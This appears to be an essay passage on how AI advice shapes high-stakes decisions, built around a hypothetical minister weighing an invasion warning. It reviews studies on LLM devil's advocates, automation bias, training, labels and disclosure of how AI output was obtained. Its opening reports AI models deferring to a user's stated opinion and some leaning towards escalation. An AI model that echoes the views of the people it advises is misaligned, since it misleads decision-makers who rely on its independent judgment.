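To make the machine's answer depend less on the minister's view, her office could hand the request to an analyst who doesn't know that view and asks only what the four brigades are doing. The evidence for this is indirect. The models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred less to a user's opinion when answering a question than when carrying out a task. People in the number puzzle also did much better when the examples were unrelated to their own guess. If neutral wording made a machine that echoes the minister half the time independent, its agreement would justify 90 per cent confidence in her view instead of 78.

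Her view could still reach the system in other ways. If she has told newspapers that war is coming, and the ministry loads press reports into the system, her opinion will be in the data. The analyst could also learn her view from the newspapers. Some models also lean towards escalation, whoever writes the question.

Another option is to ask for evidence without a verdict. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate. The recommender wasn't always the most effective, and the analyser may be preferable when the AI performs poorly. Nobody knows how well the minister's system predicts invasions, so there is a decent case for leaving the 85 off the page. She would then have to form her own estimate from the evidence about the brigades and, if included, the hospitals.

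### Artificial devil's advocates

Groups have long tried to get members to speak up by appointing a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured option. A person given this job may not believe the arguments or may worry about annoying everyone, but an AI has no standing in the group to lose.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, saw one from an AI model, and then discussed the case with the group. In some groups, a chatbot played devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI model's prediction or the majority's view, either only at the start of the discussion or throughout it. The other groups had no devil's advocate.

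Only the chatbot that argued against the AI's prediction throughout made groups significantly more accurate, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). With four versions to compare, one such result could well be luck. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. The researchers also did not find that any version made groups less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, which is what the minister would most need. If the ministry tries a devil's advocate anyway, these results suggest having it argue against the 85 per cent figure instead of the minister's opinion.

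The members of those groups were equals. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups more like a ministry, in which some people had power over others. They put 96 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe choice, such as promoting a manager with a proven record, and juniors towards a bolder one.

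Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In one version, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight turns. In the other, the junior member could also send the AI private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior member knew about this.

| Juniors' average ratings (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
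| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Juniors who disagreed felt worse when the AI relayed their views, though this should have protected them. One junior had expected an opinion to get more recognition coming from the AI, and felt intimidated when it didn't. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If a machine's apparent objectivity gave its opinions extra weight, the relayed messages should have benefited too. Perhaps seniors give a machine that weight only when it agrees with them, but no AI in the experiment did.

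Each version with AI had only 12 juniors, so the exact averages could easily change in a larger study. The outcomes are still discouraging, because final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time and the AI's counterarguments did little to change them. Juniors in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) noticed a similar problem. One felt less alone once the AI was disagreeing too, but another thought it would be better to save the energy and decide without AI if the outcome would be the same.

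### When an objection makes the answer look tested

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the AI's counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with decisions that the seniors would mostly have made anyway. Such a safeguard can backfire by leaving everyone believing that the group has considered both sides, even when the counterarguments had little effect on the decision.

The best result so far for AI in group discussions has a similar complication. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member knew some facts that the other two didn't. In two thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too early. It wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members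 chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with AI help and 32.6 per cent of those without.

That is a large improvement, but the AI's three jobs were never tested separately, so we can't tell how much of it came from the devil's advocacy. People in the groups with AI also sent about 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a choice, and their final votes were more often unanimous. Agreement was useful here because the group had all the facts it needed once members shared them. In the minister's meeting, the decisive fact may be known only to a foreign president. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their method helps when there is no decisive fact to bring out. In that case, extra agreement might make members more confident without improving their decision.

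A feeble objection can also mislead. Suppose a serious search for objections would turn up a strong one in 80 per cent of exercises but only 20 per cent of real attacks. If the search finds nothing strong, the minister's odds of an attack should go up by a factor of 4, which takes her from 70 per cent to about 90. But suppose the system ends every assessment with a mild paragraph headed "Alternative view". It would have written that paragraph whether or not an attack was coming, so the paragraph's weakness is not evidence either way and she should stay at 70. If she mistakes it for the result of a serious search, she will be about 20 points too confident.

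The request for an opposing case therefore needs to be demanding. The office could ask for the strongest argument that this is an exercise, along with the evidence that would distinguish it from an invasion, and then send somebody to look for that evidence. Asking whether the field hospitals have moved is much more useful than getting a paragraph on how intentions are hard to read. Involving the minister's adviser would also help. Chiang and colleagues cite research that dissent works best when it comes from somebody who believes it, as the adviser does.

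### Would a leader ask for objections?

The case for an AI objector is that it can voice doubts human advisers keep to themselves. According to Small Wars Journal's essay on the "Chief Skeptic", members of the Kennedy administration who doubted the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs censored themselves to protect their standing. An AI could have raised their doubts repeatedly without risking anyone's career, while a human adviser who did so might no longer be invited to meetings.

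The essay also imagines such a system in the debate before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The system would have required an estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure, given the temperature data on the rubber seals. Its two authors, who teach at the US Army's staff college, think a stark number would have made the launch nearly indefensible. That depends on who supplied the number. Managers determined to launch could have produced a reassuring one, which might have been harder to argue with than their vague assurances.

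The usual objection to an automated devil's advocate is that the leader decides whether to switch it on, and some evidence suggests leaders would be tempted to leave it off. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, people whose devil's advocate kept arguing against the AI's prediction made the most accurate decisions, but gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their group's teamwork. A leader who judged the tool by how the meeting felt would probably drop the only version that worked.

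A ministry could take the choice away from her by requiring officials to run the sceptic before every meeting on the use of force. She could still ignore it, as the seniors did, and more easily than she could ignore an adviser, because everyone would know that it generates objections to everything. But the minutes would show that the hospitals had come up. The machine could improve on human advisers for a minister who wants objections but whose staff are afraid of her, though it would do much less for a minister who doesn't want them.

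### Accountability and training

Another proposal is to tell decision-makers in advance that they will have to justify how they used the machine, which should make them check more and trust weak evidence less. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance.

A test closer to the minister's situation would measure whether accountability stops people from following advice only when it suits them. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned such a test by repeating their earlier Dutch experiment and making some participants accountable beforehand. Their abstract describes the design but gives no results.

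Accountability could also make things worse, because an official, like the school therapist who worried about liability, may follow the machine because that is easier to defend. It would be better to ask the minister afterwards whether she checked for field hospitals than whether she followed the system.

Training has a somewhat better record. In an experiment with 144 students, Skitka gave one group the usual instruction that they could check the computer's directions against their gauges and map. A second group was told that they must check, and a third also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes.

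| Training | Wrong directions followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference, and the students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong directions. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction on the screen had no effect, so an instruction at the foot of the minister's page to check the output would probably do little. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed because the computer hadn't reported them, which is the same kind of problem as the absent field hospitals.

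Training may partly explain why West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use AI systems, but warn that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official suggested the rush to deploy the tools might be the reason.

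### Labels and written standards

Telling people that a machine wrote an argument may not make it less persuasive. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase by an estimated 0.11 points, and a change of more than about 2 points in either direction is unlikely given the data. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the argument.

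Other results are less clear. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be significantly less persuasive when an AI was named as the author. But as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's ratings of a political message don't always match how much it changes their views. Gallegos and colleagues' own study used policies on which few people had firm opinions, so it doesn't show how an AI label would affect a minister who already agrees with the message.

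A label saying that a machine wrote the minister's three pages is a weak safeguard because she already knows that. She doesn't know what her office asked the machine, what data it had or how many times the aide ran it, and those facts determine how much its agreement should count.

American intelligence analysts already have to disclose some facts of this kind. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards, requires them to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very likely", which means 80 to 95 per cent. The directive's effect is hard to measure because it applies across the American agencies, leaving no similar agency without it for comparison. A rule like this would cover the minister's pages only if it applied to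 the aides in her own office as well as the intelligence service.

The closest experiments come from Hood. Experienced professionals made more accurate decisions when they could choose how much explanation the AI gave them, whichever level they chose. People who didn't consider themselves experts were more likely to accept its recommendations when the format changed each time, which is a reason to give every briefing page the same layout. These results support disclosure only loosely, because an explanation of how an AI reached its answer is different from a record of how somebody obtained that answer.

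### What the minister's page would say

Suppose the aide ran the request four times and kept the last result. With full disclosure, the first page might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 85 per cent chance of an attack within the month. This is the highest of four runs. The others gave 60, 45 and 70 per cent. |
| Question | "Assess the evidence that the exercise is cover for an invasion." The minister's office wrote it, knowing her view, and reworded it after each run. |
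| Data | Satellite images of the border roads. No images of medical depots, and no records of last year's exercise. |
| Threshold | The image software counts a vehicle as a tank if it scores 60 out of 100. This gives 540 tanks. A threshold of 80 would give 310. |
| Track record | None. Nobody has compared this system's invasion forecasts with what happened. |
| Estimates made beforehand | Minister 70 per cent, adviser 25 per cent. |
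| Strongest opposing case | The same brigades came to the border last year and went home. Nobody has seen field hospitals or blood supplies moving up. |
| What would settle it | New images of the medical depots, available tomorrow. |

This evidence gives the minister little reason to change her estimate from 70. She had already counted the four brigades, the question assumed an invasion, and the aide kept the run that suited her best. She still has good reason to worry about an attack, and she can order the images of the depots.

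The page would help the adviser at least as much, because he could point to the line about data and ask why nobody included the medical depots.

The software should record the number of runs automatically, so that nobody has to rely on the aide for it. The disclosures should also be at the top of the page, next to the result. In the intelligence estimate of November 1967, the caveats were deep in the text, and senior readers seem to have missed them.
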